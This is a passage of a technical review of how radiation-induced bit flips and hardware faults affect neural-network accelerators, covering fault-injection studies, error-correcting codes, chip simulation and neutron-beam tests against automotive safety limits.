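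The 16 models were five text generators, four image generators, a speech recogniser, a text classifier, three convolutional image classifiers and two vision transformers. Transformers, which include most modern language models, use a mechanism called attention to calculate how relevant each part of the input is to the others. The engineers mostly flipped bits in activations, including the attention scores. They counted a bit as safe if flipping it reduced quality by no more than a set limit, such as one percentage point of accuracy for image classifiers.

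| Format | Fraction bits | Lowest bits that were safe in every model tested | With two adjacent flips | With three adjacent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| BF16 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| FP32 | 23 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

These limits come from the image generators, and the image classifiers tolerated more. ResNet-50 tolerated flips in the lowest 11 bits of FP16, which are the ten fraction bits and the lowest exponent bit. A flip in that exponent bit doubles or halves the number.

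Quality can collapse within a few bit positions above the safe ones. The engineers measured the perplexity of Llama 3 8B, a language model. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts text, and without faults it was 6.6. When they flipped the lowest exponent bit in 1% of the targeted FP16 values, perplexity rose to 6.8. Flipping the second exponent bit raised it to 7.0, and flipping the third, which multiplies or divides a number by 16, raised it to 98.6. This collapse came slightly above the boundary between fraction and exponent, where the paper places it.

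The engineers also flipped bits at random positions. All 16 models stayed within 1% of their normal quality when up to one value in 10,000 had a flipped bit, but quality fell rapidly at around one in 1,000.

The effect of a permanent fault depended on which value the bit was stuck at, except in the low fraction bits, which were harmless either way. A sign bit stuck at 0, which makes every affected value positive, could increase perplexity more than 1,500-fold. A sign bit stuck at 1 increased it by less than 10%, because attention scores are typically already negative or close to zero.

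Layers of the same network also differed in their sensitivity to noise. The engineers added slight random noise to one layer of Llama 3 8B at a time. The model's perplexity rose by a factor of 12.5 when the noise was in the most tolerant layer and by a factor of about 175,000 when it was in the most sensitive one.

The safety limits are averages. A loss of one percentage point on the 5,000 test images means 50 more wrong answers, and a car maker would need to know whether any of those 50 images contained a pedestrian.

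### Protecting some bits more than others

The AMD engineers used these results to design an error-correcting code that, unlike ordinary SECDED, does not protect every bit equally. It gives the sign and exponent full SECDED, corrects only single errors in the upper fraction bits, and leaves the lowest bits unprotected. This makes the correction circuit 27.8% smaller.

The design also stores the less important bits in a section of memory that runs at a lower voltage. The engineers calculate that this cuts the energy per read by about 17% for BF16 and 14% for the other two formats, before counting the circuits that link the two voltages. It also makes the memory about 4% larger. The net saving is unclear. The paper estimates that the linking circuits use about 2% of the memory's energy, which would leave most of the saving, but it also gives a net saving of 6.3 femtojoules per BF16 read, which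 is less than 1% on the same scale. The team has not yet built the memory.

With the smaller code, two errors in sign or exponent bits can look like one error in a fraction bit, so the hardware flips a correct bit and leaves the two wrong ones unchanged. Ordinary SECDED avoids this because an odd number of its checks fail for one error and an even number for two. The new code saves check bits by using even patterns for single errors in the upper fraction bits as well. Two soft errors in the same word are rare, but if an exponent bit is permanently stuck, a single soft error can cause the same failure. An extra check bit prevents this, and the engineers suggest it for safety-critical uses.

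They also estimated failure rates for an 8-megabyte memory, assuming 1,000 FIT per megabit, far more than the 15 that AMD measured in its 16-nanometre chips. The memory would have 64,000 FIT without protection, about 0.004 with ordinary SECDED and about 0.005 with the new code. With the low-voltage section, wrong corrections raise the figure to about 127 FIT under a separate set of assumptions. The engineers argue that these wrong corrections affect only fraction bits and do no harm. A car maker would have to show that for its own network, since 127 FIT is well above the limit of 10 for a whole chip.

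The new code covers activations and running totals but not weights, which keep full protection because the network reuses them. Flipping the sign bit in BF16 weights raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity to about 130,000. The code also does not help with 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, which have too few fraction bits to leave any unprotected. The engineers did not test integers, so the results are of little direct use for an integer accelerator like Tesla's.

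### Language models and robot arms

A graphics processor also handles numbers that are not part of the network, such as the memory addresses of the network's weights. To include these, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in registers, the small stores from which the processor's instructions take their inputs, while language models ran. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, running each model 4,000 times.

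On average, a single flip caused a crash or changed the generated text in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight flips would cause at least one failure in 85.9% of runs, so the flips seem to have had little influence on one another.

The 21.7% is more than ten times the highest propagation probability in the 2025 review's table, partly because it includes crashes, which far outnumbered silent corruptions at most bit positions. Many crashes occurred because a bit flip made an address point outside the program's memory. The team also counted any change in the text as an error, even if the meaning stayed the same.

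Among the silent corruptions, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses that the hardware still accepted. In one run, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The most dangerous bit was bit 30, the top exponent bit in FP32. Flipping it silently changed the output text in about 24% of runs with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Flipping the sign bit did far less harm than flipping bit 30.

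The final layer, which scores every possible next word, was the most sensitive type of component. In the smaller Qwen3 model, an error in that layer's output led to a wrong result more than 18% of the time, compared with generally less than 2% for normalisation layers. The weak points varied among the numbered layers inside each model. In the larger Llama model, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate of nearly 30%. Li and colleagues found AlexNet most vulnerable in its last layers, but protecting only the last layers of the larger Llama model would leave its first layer exposed.

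These experiments are slow. Summarising a single passage took trillions of instructions, so the team used only one text or question per task. Other inputs could give different results.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, a task closer to driving than writing text is. With INT8 weights, 300 random flips reduced one model's success rate in simulated tasks only from 88% to 80%. With BF16 weights, ten or more random flips in a related model produced "not a number" results, which stop the controller from working. This is consistent with the 48% chance that ten random flips in BF16 weights hit at least one top exponent bit.

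Deliberately chosen flips were far more damaging than random ones. Three chosen flips in the INT8 weights reduced the first model's success to 0 out of 50 attempts. Models that refine each movement over several steps needed about 100 to 300 chosen flips. With one of those models, a real arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with random flips and none with 100 chosen flips. The team flipped only the stored weights, not their quantization step sizes or the activations, so the good results with random flips do not cover every part of the memory.

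### Hardware that software cannot reach

Software can flip only bits that a program can read or write. In their 2017 experiments, Li and colleagues left out main memory, the processor cores and the connections between components. They also left out the accelerator's control logic, which determines what the hardware does next and where each result goes. A flip in this logic could make the accelerator skip part of a layer or write a whole block of activations to the wrong place. Flipping one weight or activation at a time never produces these errors, so a low propagation probability from those tests doesn't apply to control faults.

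Injecting faults into instructions closes part of this gap, because registers also hold addresses and loop counters. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that does this for a complete driving system. It flips register bits in both the central processor and the graphics processor, so that errors can spread through the rest of the driving software. Such tools still can't reach the scheduler, which chooses the instructions to run next, or the circuits that decode them.

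Injecting faults through software can also require changing the program under test. Fast attention programs combine several steps into one and never store the intermediate scores where other software could change them, so the AMD engineers had to replace these programs with a version that performs the steps separately. The mathematics is the same, but the hardware runs different operations than it would in a finished product.

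Researchers need a detailed simulation of the chip to inject faults into a scheduler. Chai and colleagues note that such simulations can run orders of magnitude slower than a real graphics processor. Manufacturers rarely publish the internal designs of their newest chips, so most available simulators represent older processors.

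## Fault injection in simulated chips

Chip designers describe a circuit in source code before a factory makes it. At register-transfer level (RTL), the usual level of detail, the code specifies what every storage element will hold after the next clock tick, given what they all hold now. Most of these elements are flip-flops. A simulator running this code can pause at any tick, flip the bit in any of them and continue. It can therefore inject faults into the schedulers, decoders and address counters that fault injection in software misses.

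Injecting faults into a simulated chip takes a lot of computing time. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, simulated the first layer of ResNet-50 on a complete chip with a processor, caches and a research accelerator called Gemmini. One pass took between 29 minutes and more than six hours, depending on the size of the accelerator's arithmetic array. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, worked with a design that has 211,245 signals. They estimate that flipping each one in a separate run would have taken about 488 days, even with many runs in parallel.

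Tonetto and colleagues avoid this by running the network in ordinary software and simulating only the arithmetic array, and only for the block of numbers that the fault will affect. Simulating the array alone cut the time for the ResNet-50 layer to between 4 and 20 seconds. Across ten image networks with 8-bit integers, an average of 0.55% of flips inside the simulated array changed the top category, compared with 2.98% of flips made directly in software. They attribute the gap to masking inside the hardware, which software injection leaves out. Software injection can therefore overestimate the harm from some faults, and it can also underestimate harm because it omits control faults.

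### Two million flips per network

Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues describe *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) as the first large RTL study of a commercial accelerator. The Ethos-U55 is a small design that chip makers build into products such as wearables, security cameras and medical devices. It comes in four sizes, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 multipliers.

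The team tested two image classifiers, CifarNet and ResNet-18, and a speech recogniser, Wav2Letter. For each network they injected more than two million faults, one per run, and simulated each run to the end. They counted a fault as a silent corruption if it changed the top category or, for speech, the word error rate. They assumed that ECC or parity bits already protected the memories, so the results cover only the flip-flops and the logic between them. They also left out crashes, which are easier to detect.

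Two million is still a tiny sample of the hundreds of billions of possible faults. To get a failure rate for the whole accelerator, the team used a sum:

silent corruptions per inference ≈ Σ Pᵢ × Sᵢ

An inference is one run of the network on one input. Each i stands for one flip-flop in one clock cycle, Pᵢ is the chance that it flips, and Sᵢ is the chance that the flip changes the answer. A statistical tool samples faults from each unit of the accelerator and scales up the result. The sum excludes strikes that flip several bits at once.

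### Small units that do much of the damage

A unit's size was a poor predictor of its share of the failures. The most vulnerable unit was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data passes through the multipliers. A flip there can send many correct numbers to the wrong place. Flips in the activation unit, which has almost the same area, did far less harm because functions such as ReLU mask many errors.

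The weight decoder, which reads the stored weights and passes them to the multipliers, was also sensitive. One wrongly decoded weight can be used in many multiplications. The unit that fetches data from main memory is twice as large but contributed about as much, since the Ethos-U55 reuses data heavily and the fetch unit is often idle.

These rankings change with the network. The fetching unit could be more vulnerable than the activation unit with ResNet-18 but not with CifarNet. CifarNet had the lowest failure rate on all four sizes of the accelerator, and Wav2Letter had the highest. Of the four sizes, the 32-multiplier version was the most tolerant. Changing the number of multipliers also altered the results for the other units, because it changes how the accelerator divides up the work.

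Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process lowered the units' failure rates by a factor of 3.3 on average. The trend may not continue, because Xiong and colleagues measured more flips in 5-nanometre flip-flops than in 7-nanometre ones. Newer processes also increase the importance of voltage glitches, which a particle can cause in the logic between flip-flops and which a flip-flop may store as a wrong bit. Including these glitches raised the estimated failure rate of every unit.

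*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* shows how much the effect of a bit flip depends on the network. In a simple network for handwritten digits, up to about 25% of flips in the accumulator's running totals caused a wrong classification. In LeNet, which has more redundancy, the figure was about 2.5% on the same digits. It reached 30% in a version of LeNet that classifies colour photographs. Even without faults, that version was right only 70.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the digits, so its correct answers probably scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. A car maker that retrains its network would therefore have to repeat the tests, even if the chip stayed the same.

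### From 10 FIT to a limit per inference

Tyagi and colleagues allot the accelerator a part of the whole chip's 10 FIT limit for ASIL D, in proportion to its area. They put the smallest Ethos-U55 at 0.12 of the area of a chip like Tesla's:

10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT = 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour

An inference takes 0.3 milliseconds, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours. Multiplying this by the limit of 1.2 FIT gives about 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference, or one in ten million billion. The paper prints 0.12 FIT at one point, but its limits per inference match 1.2 FIT. The largest version has an area share of 0.27, so its limit is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference.

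All four sizes missed the ASIL D limit but met the looser limit of 100 FIT that the team used for ASIL B and C. In the paper's introduction, the failure rates are below 10⁻¹⁶, which would meet the ASIL D limit, but in the results section they are at or above it.

The limit depends on debatable assumptions. An area share of 12% looks too high for a design with 32 multipliers, given that each of Tesla's two accelerators has 9,216. A smaller share would make the limit stricter. But the calculation also assumes that the accelerator runs constantly. If it ran 30 inferences a second, it would be busy less than 1% of the time, and 1.2 FIT would allow about 110 times as many failures per inference.

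The rate at which particles flip bits also has to come from outside the simulation. The team used published measurements of 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops at 16 nanometres and 10 FIT at 7 nanometres. These measurements cover only alpha particles, so including neutrons would raise the rates.

The simulation covers only the accelerator, so it leaves out faults in the processor that sends it tasks and in the software that uses its results. The tests also can't show how a car would behave. A wrong classification in one frame might make the car brake, or the tracking software might discard the error.

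### Protecting the accelerator for less than double the area

Lockstep, the obvious remedy, requires a second copy of the accelerator, which adds at least 100% to the area. Tyagi and colleagues looked for a smaller combination of protections. For each unit, they considered either duplicating it and comparing the results or building it with hardened flip-flops, which particles are less likely to flip. Hardening every unit added about 60% to the area and narrowly missed the limit.

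Combining the two methods met the limit. The smallest version at 16 nanometres duplicated the traversal unit and the weight decoder and hardened the rest. The paper's abstract gives the extra area as 38%, while the detailed results for the speech recogniser give 53%, both well below 100%. The early gains required the least extra area. Adding 15% brought the failure rate down to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and reaching the limit took roughly another 30%.

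The largest version needed duplicates of five of its six units. Selective protection may therefore save much less in a car's main accelerator, which has thousands of multipliers.

### Misdirected totals and stalled pipelines

In Gemmini's arithmetic array, a flip in a single control bit can spoil many results. Each multiplier keeps a running total, and a one-bit signal makes it replace that total with the one from the multiplier above. The signal should stay off during a calculation. If a flip turns it on in one multiplier, the signal also travels down the column and overwrites the total in every multiplier below. Tonetto and colleagues found that flips in the upper rows were more harmful for this reason, so a designer could protect those rows first.

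Other control faults stop the accelerator altogether. Sotiropoulos and colleagues studied these in a network that helps the Belle II particle physics experiment decide which collisions to record. They injected 1.4 million flips at a rate far above the real one, and almost every run of the full design failed, so the results are useful only for comparisons. When the team relied mainly on checks at the final output, the average time to failure appeared to be 110 microseconds, two and a half times the 44 microseconds they measured by monitoring the connections between stages. A stage could stall well before the output showed a problem, so a test that checks only the output can overstate an accelerator's reliability.

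### Faults that stay for the whole run

To simulate a permanent fault, engineers usually hold one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 for the whole run. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, did this in a model of a data-centre graphics processor that represents individual logic gates and is therefore more detailed than RTL. They cut the model down to two of the processor's cores and ran 63 short programs, mostly additions, multiplications and matrix products. The work still took three million simulator-hours, or more than 340 years on a single simulator.

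The errors looked very different from random single-bit flips. Of 600 million corrupted values, 51% had turned into zero and 48% into some other valid number. Only 1% had become infinity or "not a number", so a check for those special values would miss nearly all the errors. Over 60% of those other valid numbers had more than one flipped bit. High bits, including the exponent, flipped less often than low ones.

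Faults in control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a core's output. The output memory held zeros at the start of each test, and many of the zeros in the results remained there because a control fault stopped a core from writing its output. In a car, that memory might instead hold results from an earlier frame, which would look much more plausible than a block of zeros.

The programs were too short to show how such errors affect a network's decisions. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied their effects on language-model training. They simulated permanent faults in parts of NVIDIA's H100 processor, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns and replayed patterns of this kind in software during 7,664 training runs. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with normal text prediction, but some of the models that passed this measure did worse on other language tests.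 The same method could work for driving networks, although a network in a car can't correct errors through later training steps as these models could.

Permanent faults in stored weights are easier to study, because software can hold a weight's bit at 0 or 1. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this in a digit classifier and an object detector with FP32 weights. All the harmful faults were in exponent bits. In the digit classifier, the early convolution layers were more vulnerable than the final layers, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for soft errors in AlexNet. The difference may have more to do with which values were corrupted than with how long the faults lasted. During a single inference, a stuck weight bit has the same effect as a flipped one, but Li and colleagues also flipped bits in activations and intermediate results.

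### Testing an automotive accelerator on an emulator

Engineers can speed up chip simulation with an emulator, a machine whose programmable hardware takes on the structure of the circuit. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues (2025) ran NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, NVDLA, on an emulator and simulated the rest of the computer in software, which was about 1,000 times faster than simulating everything. Single faults reduced an image classifier's accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. These faults were in signals that a safety analysis had marked as critical, so random faults would probably do less harm.

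*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, by Likhopoy, Park and colleagues at Samsung and Siemens, describes how engineers used an emulator to check the self-test of a car chip's accelerator. The self-test runs fixed tasks and compares a checksum of the results with the correct one. ISO 26262 requires at least 90% fault coverage for ASIL B, and the engineers aimed for 91.21% to allow for sampling error. A workload from the product's real software detected only 38% of the permanent faults they could inject in one processing unit. After seven rounds of revision, the test detected 82%.

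The final coverage for the accelerator was 91.49%, just above the target. The control block reached only 63%, and even that overstates how well the self-test detects harmful faults, because coverage also includes faults that cannot affect the output, such as those in logic whose result is never used. Of the 2,050 faults that the engineers could inject in the control block, the self-test raised an alarm for 241. Another 93 changed a monitored signal without raising an alarm, and the rest had no visible effect in these tests.

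The control block hardly lowers the total because the engineers weighted each block by its estimated failure rate, which they based on its transistor count, and this gave the control block a weight of 2%. The Ethos-U55 results suggest that size can understate the importance of control logic, at least for soft errors. If the control block had counted twice as much, the total would have been about 90.9%, below the engineers' target.

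## Tests of real chips in particle beams

Simulations show what a bit flip does, but engineers need to test a working chip in a neutron beam to measure how often flips occur and check whether the simulated faults resemble real ones. The beam hits every circuit in its path, including the schedulers and control logic that software injection can't reach.

### Eighteen centuries a minute

Much of this work takes place at ChipIR, a beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England. Its neutrons have roughly the same spread of energies as those cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre in an hour, while ChipIR delivers about 3.5 million a second through the same area, nearly a billion times the natural rate. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*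 that one minute in this beam equals 1,844 years of natural exposure.

Engineers convert the errors they count into FIT by dividing by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre, then multiplying by the natural rate and by a billion hours:

FIT = errors ÷ (neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10⁹

A chip that barely met the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D would fail about once every six minutes at ChipIR. An hour without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 FIT. A test that records a hundred errors measures the rate to within about 20%, but with only ten errors the true rate could be half the measured one or nearly double it.

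The conversion assumes that neutrons cause errors one at a time, as they would on the road. Experimenters therefore keep the beam weak enough, or the runs short enough, that two strikes in one run are very unlikely.

It also assumes that the beam has the right mix of energies. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes a test by NVIDIA engineers in which the neutron count was 1.84 times as high for the full spectrum as for neutrons above 10 million electronvolts, the usual cut-off. When the engineers weakened the beam tenfold, the FIT figures were much higher than expected. They concluded that chips with smaller transistors need better tests at low neutron energies.

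A strong beam can also damage the chip, which would not happen in a car on the road. ISIS's *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022) describes intermittent errors from such damage in the main memory of graphics processors. NVIDIA's researchers had to separate these errors from the soft errors before they could use the results.

### A wrong output with no visible cause

In a typical test, a host computer outside the beam sends known inputs to the chip and compares each output with a stored correct one. A watchdog program restarts the chip if it stops responding. The comparison can show, for example, that the chip missed a pedestrian, but it can't show whether the cause was a flipped bit in a weight, a wrong multiplication or a scheduler that skipped some of the work.

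NASA tested SAKURA-I, an AI accelerator with 20 megabytes of on-chip memory, in a proton beam. The chip made wrong predictions and its confidence scores changed, but the test did not reveal what caused the upsets.

Experimenters can partly isolate the source of an error by narrowing the beam to spare the main memory, or by running one part of a network at a time. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) combines beam tests with hardware simulation and software fault injection to trace errors to their origin.

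### Graphics processors with and without ECC

An older benchmark, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), reports tests of two generations of NVIDIA data-centre processors, the 28-nanometre K40 and the 12-nanometre V100, at ChipIR and at Los Alamos in the United States. The paper puts the total exposure at more than 380,000 years of normal operation. That looks too low, because each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, and one day at the stated intensity equals about 2.7 million years.

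On the K40, the team ran the networks with and without ECC, which protected the registers, caches and other on-chip memory. ECC reduced the rate of silent corruptions by only 21% for YOLOv1 and 13.6% for Faster R-CNN, which detect objects, and by 22% for ResNet, which classifies images. In plain matrix multiplication, it had reduced silent errors about tenfold. ECC helps less in a neural network because the network would have masked many of the errors that ECC corrects.

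The critical share, meaning the proportion of silent corruptions that changed what the network detected, was much higher with ECC on. It rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. Combining these shares with the total rates gives the absolute number of critical errors for the same exposure:

| Network | ECC | All silent corruptions | Critical share | Critical corruptions |
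|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | off | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| YOLOv1 | on | 79 | 61% | 48 |
| Faster R-CNN | off | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | on | 86 | 25% | 22 |

If the measurements are taken literally, ECC made critical errors six times as frequent in one network and four times as frequent in the other. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the higher share of critical errors to ECC removing the milder memory errors and leaving those that start in unprotected circuits. But that can't explain why critical errors became more frequent. If ECC had removed only harmless errors from YOLOv1, the critical share would have risen only from 8% to 10%.

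Chance could explain the results, depending on how many errors the team saw. The paper gives the shares but not the counts. For YOLOv1, the smallest counts that round to the published shares are 1 critical error in 12 without ECC and 11 in 18 with it. Even with so few errors, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries if the true shares were equal. The absolute rates are less certain, because with those counts an apparent sixfold rise would occur about once in 20 tries even if ECC had no effect on critical errors. With 100 silent corruptions in each configuration, chance would be practically ruled out. For Faster R-CNN, the shares could come from 1 error in 19 and 1 in 4, which would be too few to show a real difference.

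A difference between the test runs, such as in the images used, may also have contributed. The safest conclusion is that ECC did not visibly reduce critical errors on this chip, not that it caused them. The comparison also covers only the older processor, because the team tested the V100 only with ECC on. The V100's main memory sits so close to its processor that the beam would have hit both.

However, ECC also raised the rate of detected errors by up to 30%, partly because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in a word. Detected errors were already more frequent than silent ones in every network tested.

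ECC can still correct errors in the memory it protects. *Trikarenos* (2024) presents a 28-nanometre processor that its designers tested with neutrons and protons. A circuit called a scrubber, which regularly reads the memory and repairs errors, corrected every fault in the ECC-protected memory. The team's highest estimate of the flip rate would correspond to about 140 FIT per megabit at sea level.

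### One strike, a block of errors

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also examined matrix multiplication, which made up 70% to 86% of the networks' operations. They compared each result with the correct matrix and sorted the errors by shape: a single wrong number, a row or column, a rectangular block, or a random scatter. In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one number.

The blocks arise from the way a graphics processor divides its work. It cuts a large matrix into tiles and gives each to a group of small processing units. Within a group, 32 threads, or parallel strands of the program, carry out the same instruction together as what NVIDIA calls a warp. If a neutron upsets the scheduler, all 32 threads can produce wrong numbers, and if some threads fail to wait for the others, the whole tile may be wrong. ECC can't correct these errors because the numbers are already wrong when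 they reach memory. Rows and single errors more often begin in memory, where ECC can catch them.

Gate-level simulations support this. Tung and colleagues found that errors in their simulated graphics processor recurred in patterns aligned with warps, so they recommend injecting related errors rather than independent ones.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested how much the shape of an error matters by injecting four types of fault into YOLOv3, an object detector, while it ran on a V100: a single flipped bit, a random number in place of one result, random numbers throughout a warp, and zeros throughout a warp. The mix of all four caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips alone with FP32, and 3.53 times as many with FP16. The share of errors that were critical with the mix was close to the share in beam tests, which was 27% for FP32 and 21% for FP16.

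Zeros did far less harm than random numbers. With FP32, zeros changed the output in 4% of injections, perhaps because networks already contain many zeros. Random numbers throughout a warp caused critical errors in about half of injections.

The 8.66-fold gap is a strong reason not to rely on single flips, but engineers cannot apply it elsewhere as a correction factor. The team injected 2,000 faults of each type, and nothing shows that real strikes cause them in equal numbers. It also ran the injections on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which probably brought the two sets of results closer together. An accelerator with a different design could have a different gap.

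### Google's Coral chip

Google's Coral Edge TPU is such a design, a small accelerator that uses at most 2 watts and, like Tesla's, multiplies 8-bit integers in a grid. Neither the grid nor the input buffers have error correction. In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022) tested four of these chips for 241 hours at ChipIR, the equivalent of about 30 million years of natural neutron exposure.

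The errors were much milder than on graphics processors. In tests of single convolutions, 52% to 74% of silent corruptions affected just one number. In 91% of them, the wrong value differed from the right one by 1. A plausible reason is that the chip adds up products in a longer number and then scales the total down to 8 bits, which shrinks many errors to a single step.

The table shows the team's measurements for complete networks, converted to FIT at 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. The paper's own rounded figure for ResNet-50, about 270 FIT, is higher than the table's.

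| Network | Task | Silent corruptions | Critical share | Critical corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.1 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.2 FIT |
| MobileNet v2 | Object detection | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 5 FIT |
| MobileDet | Object detection | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The two object detectors had almost the same rate of silent corruptions, but MobileDet had seven times as many critical ones. Rech Junior and colleagues attribute this to MobileDet outputting half as many numbers, which makes each one matter more. Its critical corruption rate of 34 FIT is more than three times the limit for an entire ASIL D chip, even though over 95% of its silent corruptions were harmless. The classifiers did far better, but such a small share of their corruptions was critical that their results are probably based on only a handful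 of critical events.

*Evaluating the Effect of 14 MeV Neutrons on Google Coral EdgeAI* (Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues, 2024) reports no misclassifications in the two classifiers tested and only minor errors in a network that labels regions of an image. However, some hardware errors could disable the chip completely. The neutrons all had about the same energy, so the results can't be converted directly into an error rate on the road.

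In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed Google's accelerators to neutrons, protons and heavier ions and found that faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output. This fits the 2022 results, in which up to 48% of the errors in convolutions affected several numbers. Their software tool injects errors of this shape, and its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. That is a much closer match than Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues got from single flips, though they tested a different chip.

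### Vision transformers

The transformer tests by Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues lasted 266 hours. The paper equates this with 258 billion years of natural exposure, but the unit should be hours, which makes it about 29 million years.

Larger models failed more often. ViT-16 had 5.3 times the failure rate of ViT-8. It has 16 attention heads, which relate parts of the image to one another, while ViT-8 has eight. ViT-16 was also more accurate, at 97% compared with 93%, so choosing the smaller model to reduce failures would also reduce accuracy. Making each head bigger had little effect on the failure rate. A model that used convolutions to prepare the image had the lowest rate, perhaps because convolutions share information between neighbouring patches of the image.

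To find out which part of the network caused wrong classifications, the team ran the parts separately in the beam, saved their corrupted outputs, and fed these into the complete network in software. The transformer layers produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the answer. The most dangerous part was the patch embedding, the first step, which turns the image into a short list of numbers. About 15% of its silent corruptions led to a wrong classification in ViT-8 and about 20% in ViT-16. This step takes a tiny share of the computation, so running it twice and comparing the results would add little work.

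### Control policies that lose their balance

Engineers might expect a network that controls movement to recover from an error, because it keeps receiving new measurements and can correct its last action. *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with four simulated walking robots. A Coral chip in the beam computed the movements, and a computer outside the beam simulated the robot's body.

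The highest failure rate was 176 FIT, with 114 FIT of silent corruptions and 62 FIT of crashes. The paper's headline result, that the rate can be up to 18 times the 10 FIT limit, is based on this figure. The figure counts every crash and silent corruption, whether or not the robot failed. It comes from the robot least affected by faults, a two-legged, two-dimensional cheetah that can't fall sideways. That robot finished every run, usually at a slightly wrong speed or position.

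The humanoid robot had a lower error rate but much worse outcomes. About 83% of its runs with a silent corruption ended early, which in this simulation means it fell, compared with 82% for a two-legged walker. The robots often kept going for a while after the first error before losing their balance.

Bodmann and colleagues conclude that feedback does not make such controllers reliable. However, the weights stayed on the chip between steps, so a flipped weight could have disturbed every later movement. Feedback is much more likely to correct one bad command than to compensate for a controller that has become permanently worse. The published results do not separate the two cases.

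### Weights that stay wrong

The Coral chip keeps a network's weights in its own memory so that it doesn't have to fetch them for every image. In *Dependable Edge Tensor Processing Units for Space*, Garrett, Roffe and George identified this cache as a critical weakness. They put the chip in a neutron beam at Los Alamos while it ran image classifiers and networks that label every pixel of an image. Across the models they tested, faults accumulated from one image to the next, and the networks became less accurate. The classifiers' confidence scores fluctuated from image to image, although nothing was wrong with the images.

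Flips accumulate in these tests largely because the beam is so intense. An hour at ChipIR delivers about 110,000 years of natural exposure, so a chip can collect many flips before anyone reloads its weights. At the 716 FIT measured for MobileNet, a Coral chip running continuously on the ground would suffer one silent corruption about every 160 years. On the road, the danger is therefore a single flipped weight that persists for the rest of a drive.

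Persistent faults also complicate the failure rate. If one flipped weight causes 5,000 wrong outputs, counting wrong outputs would exaggerate the number of strikes 5,000-fold. Counting strikes gives the right FIT, but it treats a fault that spoils a single frame the same as one that lasts for hours, so a safety engineer also needs to know how long faults last.

Short tests can miss serious faults. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports tests at ChipIR of a network called ODIN, whose artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. In runs of about 20 minutes, it kept recognising about 82% of handwritten digits. In two of six runs of about four hours, its accuracy suddenly collapsed. The paper suggests that faults other than flips in the stored connection strengths may be responsible.

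If the beam had its usual intensity, those six runs equal about 2.7 million years, and two collapses correspond to about 0.09 FIT. With only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 FIT, but even the top of that range is far below the 10 FIT limit. The network was also learning during the long runs, which could have spread an error, whereas the car networks described here keep their weights fixed while driving.

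### When an idle processor fails sooner

A processor's caches hold parts of the operating system, and corrupting these can be more dangerous than corrupting a network's weights. In August 2023, NASA tested a Xilinx Zynq-7020, a chip with an Arm processor, in a proton beam. The engineers measured how many protons the chip withstood on average before it failed, both with and without its L2 cache (the larger and slower of its two cache levels) switched on.

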